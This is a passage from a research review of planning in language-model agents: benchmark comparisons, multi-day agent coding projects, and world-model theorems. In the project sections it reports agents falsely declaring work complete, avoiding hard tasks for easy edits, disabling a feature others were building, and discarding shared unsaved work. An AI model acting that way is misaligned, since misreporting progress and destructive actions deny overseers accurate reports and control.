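The tree was ahead in every row, so these aids don't explain its advantage. They still helped a lot, since ReAct with both did as well as the tree with neither. The tree's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and no aids, the tree completed 2% of tasks and ReAct 7%, perhaps because the smaller model couldn't follow the more complicated example in the tree's prompt.

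But the tree is itself a memory aid, because a node looking for the juice doesn't have to read the record of the search for the pudding. An experiment that gave ReAct equally short records, without dividing the task in advance, would show how much of the 18-point gap in the first row comes from the shorter records.

Some of the advantage came from planning alternatives in case a step failed. A node can list several options, such as searching the kitchen and then the bedroom, and the program moves to the next when one fails. When the researchers allowed only fixed sequences of subgoals, the success rate fell from 61% to 46%. In one task, ReAct kept searching a single kitchen for wine that was in a bedroom, while the agent using the tree went on to other rooms.

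Extra computation probably explains less of the tree's advantage. Both designs could make up to 200 decisions per task. On 19 tasks that both completed with Llama 3.1 70B, the tree used 75 decisions on average and ReAct used 60, with about the same amount of text per decision. The tree took nearly twice as long (199 seconds against 109). Overall, ReAct succeeded on 33% of tasks with that model and the tree on 58%. A quarter more decisions seems unlikely to account for that difference by itself, although the gap in decisions may have been larger on the tasks that ReAct failed.

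### Searching after a failure

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, studied agents that already have a plan. Their tasks come from running an online shop, and the agent has to choose the right tool for each step from a library of 1,000. Their method works as follows:

1. At each step, ask the model for a tool ten times and use the most common answer.
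2. Record how much the ten answers disagreed, measured by their *entropy*. This is zero if all ten agree and grows as they spread over more tools.
3. If the final result is wrong, return to the step with the most disagreement, try another of the suggested tools, and redo the later steps.
4. Repeat with the next most doubtful step until the result is right or the budget runs out.

The method was compared with ReAct, LATS and Reflexion. In Reflexion, an agent writes comments on a failed attempt and then starts again. The success rates and times are for Claude Sonnet 4, and the numbers of calls are for Qwen2.5-7B.

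| Method | Success | Seconds per task | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.3% | 195 | 32 |
| LATS | 36.5% | 620 | not tested |
| Reflexion | 44.7% | 766 | 122 |
| Entropy-guided branching | 54.0% | 718 | 176 |

ReAct had one attempt at each task, while the other methods could try again after the program had compared their result with the correct answer. Agents in real jobs seldom have such a check, although a good test suite comes close. The retries account for nearly all of the gain. With the ten-fold vote at each step but no second attempt, success was 32%, and with a budget of ten attempts it rose to 60%. This is evidence that computation combined with feedback helps, but it is weak evidence about foresight, because the method finds its mistakes after making them.

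The comparison with LATS is fairer, since Wei and colleagues limited LATS to 25 visited states per task to match the average computation their own method used. LATS needs more states than that to be useful. On shorter tasks from another collection, it succeeded more often when it could visit more states, and at 50 states it matched the best version of their method but processed far more text.

Wei and colleagues also report success rates for Qwen, but their figure for ReAct looks doubtful. It is identical to Claude's, including the margin of error, although Qwen chose the expected tool less than half as often as Claude did.

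### Predicting the next page

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of lookahead. It used WebShop, a simulated store in which an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. A second language model had learned from records of earlier visits to predict the page that would follow an action. At every step, the agent proposed K promising actions, the second model predicted the page after each, and the agent read the predictions and chose. Each step therefore takes K + 2 model calls, with one to propose, K to predict and one to choose. With K = 5, a purchase that takes ten actions needs 70 calls instead of 10.

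On 200 tasks, letting an agent see a second model's predictions before choosing among five proposed actions raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 14.5% to 25.5% and that of GPT-4o from 19.0% to 26.5%. But the reactive agents made only a seventh as many model calls, and Huang and colleagues don't report what happens if an agent proposes five actions and then reconsiders them without seeing any predictions. The predictions may also have helped by giving the agent knowledge of the store that the second model had learned in training.

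If agents did better when predictions improved, that could in principle show that foresight was responsible. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of the second model, one of which was trained further so that its predicted pages would lead an agent to the same next action as the real pages. With that version, agents completed three more tasks using Qwen3-8B and one more using GPT-4o, differences too small to support a conclusion. The knowledge-graph experiments with FLARE partly control for computation, because beam search also used extra computation to explore more paths but helped less than lookahead did.

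### When a planner isn't worth adding

Software repair is the best-known case in which simple designs have kept up with elaborate ones. In 2024, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a program that follows a fixed sequence instead of letting the model decide what to do next. It finds the faulty code, writes several possible repairs and tests them, and it was competitive with the open-source agents of the time. Mini-SWE-agent, a later program from the developers of SWE-agent, is a loop of about a hundred lines in which the model chooses each shell command in turn. It has also proved competitive with much larger scaffolds.

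Agentless follows a single plan that programmers wrote in advance for all bugs, much as Agre and Chapman built their knowledge of the game into Pengi. That works because most repairs go through the same stages. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to find those stages itself, using error messages and tests as guidance. Both programs show that an agent can repair software without a separate planner that writes a new plan for each bug, but they don't show that plans are useless for this work.

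A planner also has to write good plans, which are hard to recognise. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) collected two plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. They asked people which plan looked more helpful, then gave each person one of the two at random and measured accuracy and speed. A ReAct agent running on GPT-4o worked through the same plans. People and the agent generally did better with a plan than without one, but the plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

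Automatic judges did no better at picking plans for the agent. Reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, gave the higher score to the plan that helped the agent more only 35% to 43% of the time. On the trivia questions, they scored plans with more steps higher, even though shorter plans helped the agent more. The measure of helpfulness may explain part of this, since it included speed and extra steps take time. But a developer who trained a planner on these scores could easily get longer plans that made the agent perform worse.

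Many flaws in a plan appear only when someone carries it out. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures with the least helpful plans and found that most came from carrying out a correct step badly. A planner that sees the results of each step can respond to such problems, which may be one reason replanning helped so much on the web tasks.

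### Have reasoning models taken over the planner's work?

A model that reasons at length before acting can write a plan in its first thought and revise it after each observation. If it does this well, a separate planner may make the agent more expensive to run without improving its results.

Some results suggest that a stronger model can help more than planning ahead. When Huang and colleagues tested agents on WebShop, GPT-5 in a plain ReAct loop completed 39% of the tasks, far more than GPT-4o with lookahead, which made seven times as many calls per step. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 gained 20 points, while adding lookahead to GPT-4o gained 7.5. They didn't test GPT-5 with lookahead, which might have improved it too. Erdogan and colleagues found that written reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size. When they trained the planner and executor to reason before each plan and action,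 an 8-billion-parameter version completed 53.3% of the web tasks, about as many as the 70-billion-parameter version without reasoning. Both versions kept a separate planner, so this comparison doesn't show whether an agent can do without one.

The results differ on Choi and colleagues' household tasks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, completed 33% of them in a ReAct loop, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The record of object locations, which helped most of the other models, made no difference to Phi's success rate with or without the tree of subgoals, perhaps because Phi kept track of the objects in its own reasoning. The tree did help, raising Phi's success rate to 49%. However, the agents whose output Choi and colleagues measured, all running on Llama, wrote fewer than 20 tokens per decision on average. If the scaffold kept Phi's thoughts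 that short, Phi had little chance to plan inside the loop.

Stronger models don't consistently gain less from added structure. The goal stack that Liu and colleagues tested on everyday apps helped a small model greatly and GPT-4o hardly at all. But in the household tasks without memory aids, the larger Qwen model did better with the tree, while the smaller one did worse.

None of these studies compares a leading 2026 reasoning model with and without a separate planner while allowing both versions the same amount of text. If the agent did equally well without the planner, developers could leave the planner out, but the agent might still have a plan in its thoughts. Researchers would have to read those thoughts, or edit them as in the four-in-a-row experiments, to find out whether later actions depended on a plan.

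## What holds a multi-day agent project together?

Some agents have worked on a single piece of software for days or weeks. Their builders didn't run controlled experiments, so these projects can't settle whether planning first is worth the cost. But the builders describe the files that the agents read between steps, and these show where each project kept its end goal and its plan. Five projects come with enough detail:

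- a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which the company used to test the scaffold in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025)
- a new programming language called CURSED, the subject of Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*
- a compiler that turns programs in the language C into instructions for a processor, the subject of Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*
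- a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, the subject of Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*
- a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, the subject of Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026)

| Project | Duration | Agents at once | Where the end goal was | Where the plan was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of claude.ai | Many sessions | 1 | The user's specification, and a feature list that the first session wrote | The same feature list |
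| CURSED | At least 10 weeks | 1, plus helpers | Specifications that the agent wrote after discussion with Huntley | A to-do list that the agent wrote |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | A prompt and tests from Carlini | Agents' own notes, with no overall plan |
| Browser | About 1 week | Up to about 2,000 | Instructions from Lin, and published web standards | Task lists that planning agents kept revising |
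| Bun in Rust | 11 days | 64 | The old code and its tests | A sequence of stages that Sumner chose |

Anthropic, which employs Carlini and Sumner, sells coding agents, and so does Cursor. Both companies therefore have reason to present the results favourably, although all the accounts also report failures.

### How one session hands over to the next

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a project of several days produces far more. Agents therefore work in sessions, each starting with an empty context window. Anthropic compares this to a software team working in shifts, where each new engineer remembers nothing of the previous shift.

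In Anthropic's design, the first session only prepares the ground. It writes a script that starts the program, a progress file, and a list of features. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. Each later session then does the following:

1. Read the progress file and the history of changes in git, a version-control system.
2. Choose one feature that the list still marks as failing.
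3. Write the code for it.
4. Test the feature.
5. If it works, mark it as passing, save the change in git and update the progress file.

Suppose one entry requires that users can rename a conversation. The agent that picks this entry has to find out how the program stores and displays conversations, but it can ignore most of the other entries. When it finishes, the list has one fewer failing feature, and the agent in the next session chooses from the rest. Each choice can be local because the list describes the finished product and shows what is missing. A half-built wasps' nest guides local choices in a similar way, but the wasps have no description of the finished nest.

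Seven Mental's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes two failures that the design addresses. Some agents tried to build everything in one session and ran out of context halfway through. Others found a partly finished program and declared the project complete. As Maxim's *The Discipline Layer* points out, a list on which every feature starts as failing makes it harder for an agent to decide that it has finished. This works only if the agent can't rewrite the list, so it may change only the field that records whether a feature passes. AI Engineer, a conference site, says Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

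### Who chooses the next task?

Huntley used the simplest scaffold, a loop he calls Ralph that runs an agent repeatedly with the same prompt. Each time, the agent reads the specifications and a to-do list, does the most important item, tests that part of the code and updates the list. It may use up to 500 helper agents to search the code, but only one to build and test it.

The to-do list is often wrong, and Huntley has deleted it many times. He then runs the loop with a different prompt, telling the agent to compare the code with the specifications and list what is missing. The agent can replace the list because it follows from the specifications and the current code. The agent couldn't recover a lost specification so easily.

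Huntley watched the agent's output for bad habits and changed the prompt when he found one. The agent sometimes duplicated a feature because its search had missed the original. It also wrote placeholders instead of working code, and some mornings the program didn't compile. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* recalls a demonstration of the project on 19 June 2025. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates the launch to September and reports that the language, CURSED, has a standard library and a compiler written partly in CURSED.

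The C compiler project used a similar loop with 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and no agent in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another. Carlini reports that most agents took the "next most obvious" problem. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. Even if all 16 ran without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours, so no agent carried much of the project in its context.

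The project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. This is good evidence that agents can complete a large program without an overall plan, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. When he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake, he designed a test for it.

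The arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents had to compile Linux, which is one huge job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one file in that selection, and an agent could narrow down the fault by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. The agents could again work on different bugs, but only because a person had found a way to divide the task.

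### Why Cursor added planners

Lin also began with agents of equal status, which claimed tasks in a shared file. They often held their claims too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three would have. A better method of sharing the file helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress.

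Choosing safe edits over hard parts of the browser looks like myopic selection, since a safe edit gives an immediate result while work on a hard part gives one later. However, nobody tested what the agents took into account. Carlini's agents, which had no planner, may have done better because they had more useful tests or ran on a newer model.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner set out the whole approach before the other agents began, but this was too rigid when new problems appeared. In another, a single agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged all the work. It stopped at random, did jobs it should have delegated, and claimed to be finished before it was.

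The final design divides these duties. A root planner studies the state of the project and issues tasks. It can give a whole area, such as page layout, to another planner. A worker sees only its own task. When it finishes, it sends back its changes with a note of any problems and discoveries, and the planner uses the note to decide what to do next. A worker can therefore choose its steps locally while the planners keep track of the whole browser.

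The system ran for about a week. Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) reports that people could stop a run once it had started but couldn't steer it. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. It couldn't yet run JavaScript because an agent had switched off JavaScript support while others worked on it.

Lin found that the agents did better when they could save work containing small errors. When every change had to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it. Other agents soon repaired the small errors that were allowed through, and the error rate stayed roughly constant. Small errors therefore don't have to accumulate over a long job, as long as repairs keep pace.

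It is unclear how many of these agents the project needed. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) describes a developer who directed a single agent for three days and got a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages without any third-party Rust libraries. The developer was available throughout to provide the direction that planners provided in Cursor's project.

### When the tests can't guide the next step

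Tests can guide an agent's next step only if the program runs, and for the first two days of Bun's translation, it didn't. Sumner had 535,496 lines of Zig to replace and could have translated them gradually, keeping the program working throughout. He expected from an earlier project that this would require a lot of temporary code, so he chose to translate everything at once. An agent that scored its steps by the number of passing tests would have had no reason to do this, since no translated file could pass a test until much later.

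The agents followed other cues in the meantime. For each of the 1,448 files, they compared the translation with the original and with two guides. One guide, drawn from about three hours of discussion between Sumner and Claude, matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. The other, which agents had made by tracing the old code, listed how long the program must keep each piece of data in memory. Two more agents reviewed every translation. They saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that code which had compiled without errors would free memory while another component was still using it.

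The cues changed as the work progressed. After the translation was complete, the agents worked through about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. They then got individual commands to work and finally ran the test suite, which contained a million checks and worked with either version of Bun. At each stage, an agent could take the next file, error or failing test. Sumner had chosen the order of the stages, so he provided the foresight that the agents' local choices required.

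Sumner also watched the work for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the first full run, one agent set aside unfinished changes in a folder that all the agents shared, another brought them back, and then an agent threw away everything unsaved. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the kinds of commands they had used. When he later found a fault, he usually changed the process that had produced it rather than the code.

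Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026 and that it starts 10% faster on Linux. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

### How much did the agents have to discover?

Bun needed the least discovery, because the old program already determined what every part of the new one should do. Cursor's other experiment was similar, and it is the closest of these projects to moving a code base to a new library. Agents moved Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. Over more than three weeks, they added about 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new code passed Cursor's automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

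The C compiler and the browser were new programs, but their builders did not have to work out what they should do. The rules of C are public, and GCC supplied correct results for comparison. Cursor's agents had copies of the web standards in their files and could compare screenshots with reference images. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift language, who concluded that agents are taking over rewriting and translation, which makes design and judgement more important for people.

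CURSED was the least like a copy, because no model had seen the language in training. But Huntley had discussed the requirements with the agent before it wrote any code, so in later sessions the agent had to work out only how to build the language.

In a later Anthropic experiment, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, an agent did have to decide what to build. Anthropic asked in one sentence for a tool for making retro video games, and a planner agent expanded the request into 16 features, to be built in ten stages. Anthropic had prompted the planner to describe the product and leave out technical details, since a mistake in those would spread to all the later work. Before each stage, the agent that wrote the code and another that checked it agreed on tests for the result, including 27 for one stage.

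When Anthropic removed the planner, the coding agent started work at once and produced an application with fewer features. The agent could therefore finish something from a one-line request, but it built more when the system first wrote a fuller description of the result. That description is an end goal the system formed itself, so the system with the planner was not working "without a represented end goal", even on the weak reading of that phrase.

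### What happens when the files are wrong

Some files in these projects were faulty, which created accidental experiments. The CURSED specification gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and Huntley noticed only after a month, when the agent had already wasted a lot of time. The agent couldn't have learned which meaning he wanted by comparing the code with the specification again.

Cursor had more trouble with gaps in its instructions than with errors. The agents were instructed to implement the web standards but given no priorities, so they worked on features that few websites use. They also paid too little attention to speed until Lin added explicit requirements and time limits. They were supposed to write the browser from scratch, but they used ready-made libraries until he listed the ones to avoid. The first version had a structure that couldn't be extended into a full browser. Agents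 that choose one step at a time can only choose as well as their instructions allow, and if they work for a week without supervision, they can do a lot of work on the wrong thing.

Good tests don't guarantee success either. Late in the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes, which helped, but the problem returned when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents also had a clear size target they couldn't reach. One piece of start-up code for Linux has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but their compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead.

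### How much does context management contribute?

Anthropic also removed parts of its scaffold one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to end its work early as it approached its estimated context limit, so it needed fresh sessions with written handovers. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this and could work in one long session while the program summarised older material. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold no longer had to divide the work into stages. The checking agent became unnecessary for easier tasks but still found real faults in harder ones.

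These findings rest on one engineer's judgement of a few applications. In the first comparison, the full scaffold produced a working game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. But the scaffold also cost more than 20 times as much, and the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*. Their program stores everything the agent observes, with its source, and before each decision selects the records relevant to the user's requirements. The agent still plans and acts as before. With a version of GPT-5.6, average success on three sets of tasks rose from 44.5% for a ReAct agent to 50.2% with the program. With a DeepSeek model, the average rose only from 43.8% to 45.9%, and success on one set, which required searching through documents, fell from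 68.2% to 62.7%.

Four other methods did much worse than ReAct with the GPT model, averaging between 5% and 23%. Some of them also change how the agent plans, and they may not have suited these tasks, so the low scores don't reflect context management alone. But they show that an agent can do worse with an elaborate scaffold than with a plain record of its work. The tasks allowed about 100 actions each, far fewer than a multi-day project requires.

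On these tasks, as with Anthropic's game maker, the same model did better in one scaffold than in another. So if an agent goes wrong partway through a long project, its builders should check what it could still read at that point before concluding that it can't plan far enough ahead.

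## Does success at many long tasks require a model of the world?

The files used to track a long project record what is finished and what remains, but they seldom show what each possible action would lead to. A *world model* is information sufficient to predict how actions change the environment. Rodney Brooks built his robots on the view that an agent can react to the world directly, without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs one to succeed at a wide enough range of goals. Such an agent's policy must contain the information needed to predict the environment, however its developers trained it.

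In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued similarly that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that a rule that takes the same action in every state could count as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, whereas the newer theorem is about a model that makes predictions.

### The first theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and a possible next state. For example, a robot standing at a shelf might try to grip a box and end up holding it, with some probability P.

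The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals, which it must achieve in order. A goal's *depth* is its number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 60% and δ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time.

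Theorem 1 states that anyone who can give this agent goals and observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, this gives:

- √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if δ = 0
- √(0.5/25) = 0.14 if δ = 0.5

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 501 the maximum error is again 0.10.

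The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 51 is about 0.02, or twice P, even for a perfect agent. It might therefore be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether an event happens once in a hundred attempts or never.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the robot's gripper picks up the box on 30% of attempts. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

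- Press the red button, then grip ten times and pick up the box at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then grip ten times and pick up the box more than k times.

The robot puts the box back after each successful attempt. It can't affect how often the gripper works, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier alternative:

| k | At most k pickups | More than k pickups | Better button |
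|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The investigator raises k until the robot switches from blue to red. This happens at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely alternative as long as its chance is at least half the other's. It might then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4.

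By repeating this for every transition, the investigator recovers a model of the whole environment. The agent has to do well only on a small set of these either-or goals. However, the goals are unusual because their length comes from repetition. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the button counts as one subgoal and each attempt as two, but the robot does the same thing in every attempt. In a two-day programming job, the steps differ from one another and later ones depend on earlier ones.

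### Agents that consider only the next state

In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the very next state. They prove that nobody can recover even a rough range for any transition probability from that agent's choices.

Suppose a robot can grip with its left or right hand, and always uses the left when its goal is to be holding the box one step later. Using the left hand is optimal if it succeeds 90% of the time and the right 80%, or if both succeed 1% of the time. The robot needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. Its choice still shows that the left hand is at least as reliable as the right, so the theorem rules out using the robot's choices to bound each probability separately, but not to compare actions.

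Theorem 2 doesn't cover agents that choose one action at a time using accurate long-run values. If such an agent does well on enough deep goals, Theorem 1 implies that its policy contains a world model, even if the agent never looks ahead when it acts.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

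| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every set of agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The procedure still gave fairly accurate results when the agents did well on average, so the condition may be stricter than necessary in practice.

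However, the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. To choose between two alternatives, an agent compared their probabilities in its model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model known to be there. It doesn't test whether a language model, or another agent trained without an explicit world model, would contain one.

The table is consistent with this reading, since beyond depth 50, deeper goals barely reduced the error, while more experience reduced it a great deal. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is competent according to its own model, which may be mistaken, the procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities.

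### Which agents does the theorem cover?

The investigator learns about the robot by changing its goal and seeing which button it presses, so the theorem applies only to agents whose choices depend on a goal they receive. The theorem can't show that long tasks require a represented end goal, because it assumes one.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is good at only one long task. For example, an investigator can't give other goals to the fixed rule for the Tower of Hanoi and see how its choices change. The theorem depends on the range of goals an agent can achieve, and a task can be very long without adding to that range.

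A narrow agent's policy may still contain some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who starts out treating all environments as equally likely, then learns which policy is best for a single reward. With n states and m actions, the policy gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete description of such an environment would need 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves most of it undetermined.

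Language-model agents are somewhere in between, since they accept almost any goal but succeed far more often at some kinds of work than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent stays within one failure limit on every goal. They prove that an agent that chooses from the current state and goal alone, and isn't optimal, will exceed any given failure limit δ below 1 at some goal depth. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which applies at a fixed depth, but it shows that very deep goals can't be used to get ever more accurate models from such an agent.

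Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its choices must reflect that transition's probability accurately, even if it makes mistakes elsewhere. For a goal depth of 100, they report a maximum error of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem. But an investigator must know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify, so the method suits audits in a simulator. The reported errors are also small partly because the method selects transitions on which the agent's choices already fit the truth.

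The researchers also tested how an incomplete model affects an agent's performance. In a maze with 625 states, an agent planned routes using a model it had learned from limited experience. It took nearly the best route when the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An agent can therefore finish a long task with a poor model of most of its environment, as long as the model is accurate at the steps the task depends on. In the code migration, the agent may need to predict the effects of editing the shared module, but not how the company's billing system works.

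Poor performance makes it much harder to infer a model from an agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot keeps walking to a locked door. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent would wrongly infer that the door was unlocked. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent fails at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same policy succeeds.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes dead ends. Parts of a software job may come close to meeting this condition. But no agent can repeat an irreversible payment 25 times from the same starting point, and it's unclear how much an agent has to know about actions it can take only once.

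### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but language-model agents usually choose with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to random choices, but only if δ is below 0.5.

This limit is necessary because a robot can meet the condition for δ = 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons. Its chance of success is always 50%, which is at least half the best agent's chance, since that can't exceed 100%. But we can't learn anything about the gripper from its choices, so the maximum error of 0.14 in the earlier example holds only for an agent that doesn't randomise. The new guarantee is looser even for smaller values of δ. With 25 attempts and a probability of 0.5, the maximum error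 is 0.18 instead of 0.10 at δ = 0, and 0.28 instead of 0.13 at δ = 0.4.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot might have to choose between picking up the box on a single attempt and failing several times in a row. With a 30% chance of a pickup, three failures in a row are more likely than one pickup (34% against 30%), but four are less likely (24%). If an optimal robot chooses three failures over one pickup, but one pickup over four failures, the chance of a pickup must be between about 28% and 32%.

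The result holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. After pressing the button, the robot can wander at random until it happens to reach the shelf and grip, and it can repeat this as many times as the goal requires. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and for that the robot needs to know only which alternative is likelier.

As Cifuentes points out, these goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, the robot could act optimally without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also be false if the robot were penalised for slowness. The theorem is therefore less informative about ordinary work, where an agent usually has to reach the right state quickly and recognise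 when it has finished.

### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) was titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" describes the result better, because readers could take "need" to mean that the agent consults the model when it acts.

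Suppose the robot's developers had stored its answers in a list that, for ten attempts, gives "blue" for k = 2 and "red" for k = 3. An investigator could work out from the list that the gripper succeeds about 30% of the time, but the robot would only look up an entry and press a button, without predicting anything.

Such a list couldn't cover every possible goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). An agent that could handle any of them would have to work out its answers some other way, but that doesn't have to involve search. The robot could do well on the either-or goals by pressing blue whenever k is less than 30% of the number of attempts. This short rule contains the gripper's success rate, and the robot can apply it without simulating any attempts.

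Part of the confusion is that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and some would say an ordinary policy contains one implicitly (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Zhu distinguishes three ways knowledge of the world can help an agent. It can support planning when the agent chooses an action, provide simulated practice during training, or guide actions directly through a learned policy. Theorem 1 is compatible with all three, and only the first requires the agent to look ahead when it acts.

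Researchers have to examine how an agent reaches its choices to find out which of these it does. Experiments on a Sokoban agent did this for one game by altering the agent's internal plan, which changed its moves. Tests with the either-or goals can't show which method an agent uses, because a robot that simulated ten attempts and a robot that followed the 30% rule would press the same buttons.

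## Do hard, open-ended problems require a general search over consequences?

A policy can contain a world model even if the agent never uses it to compare possible futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that agents that solve hard enough problems will make such comparisons, predicting where their actions lead and choosing the ones that reach a target, whether the task is writing software or designing a machine.

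In a conversation of September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being less of an agent. (Richard Ngo is also an AI researcher.) Yudkowsky replied that the problems he had in mind are searches for an input x that gives a high value of

score(result(x))

In the code migration, x is a series of edits, result(x) is the code they produce, and the score might be the number of tests that pass. Yudkowsky said he would have learned something very new about intelligence if such problems turned out not to be search problems.

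But a problem can have this form even if the solver doesn't search. Chess has this form, yet Ruoss and colleagues' network plays it very well without an explicit search. To show that hard problems require search, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why the foresight a solver has already learned wouldn't be enough.

### From obstacles to wanting

Soares gives a reason in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. We can set out the argument of this 2023 post as four premises:

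1. Hard, long tasks meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. No stored plan or set of habits covers all of them.
3. To succeed anyway, a system has to get round each obstacle and then aim again at the same target.
4. A system that does this acts as if it wants the target.

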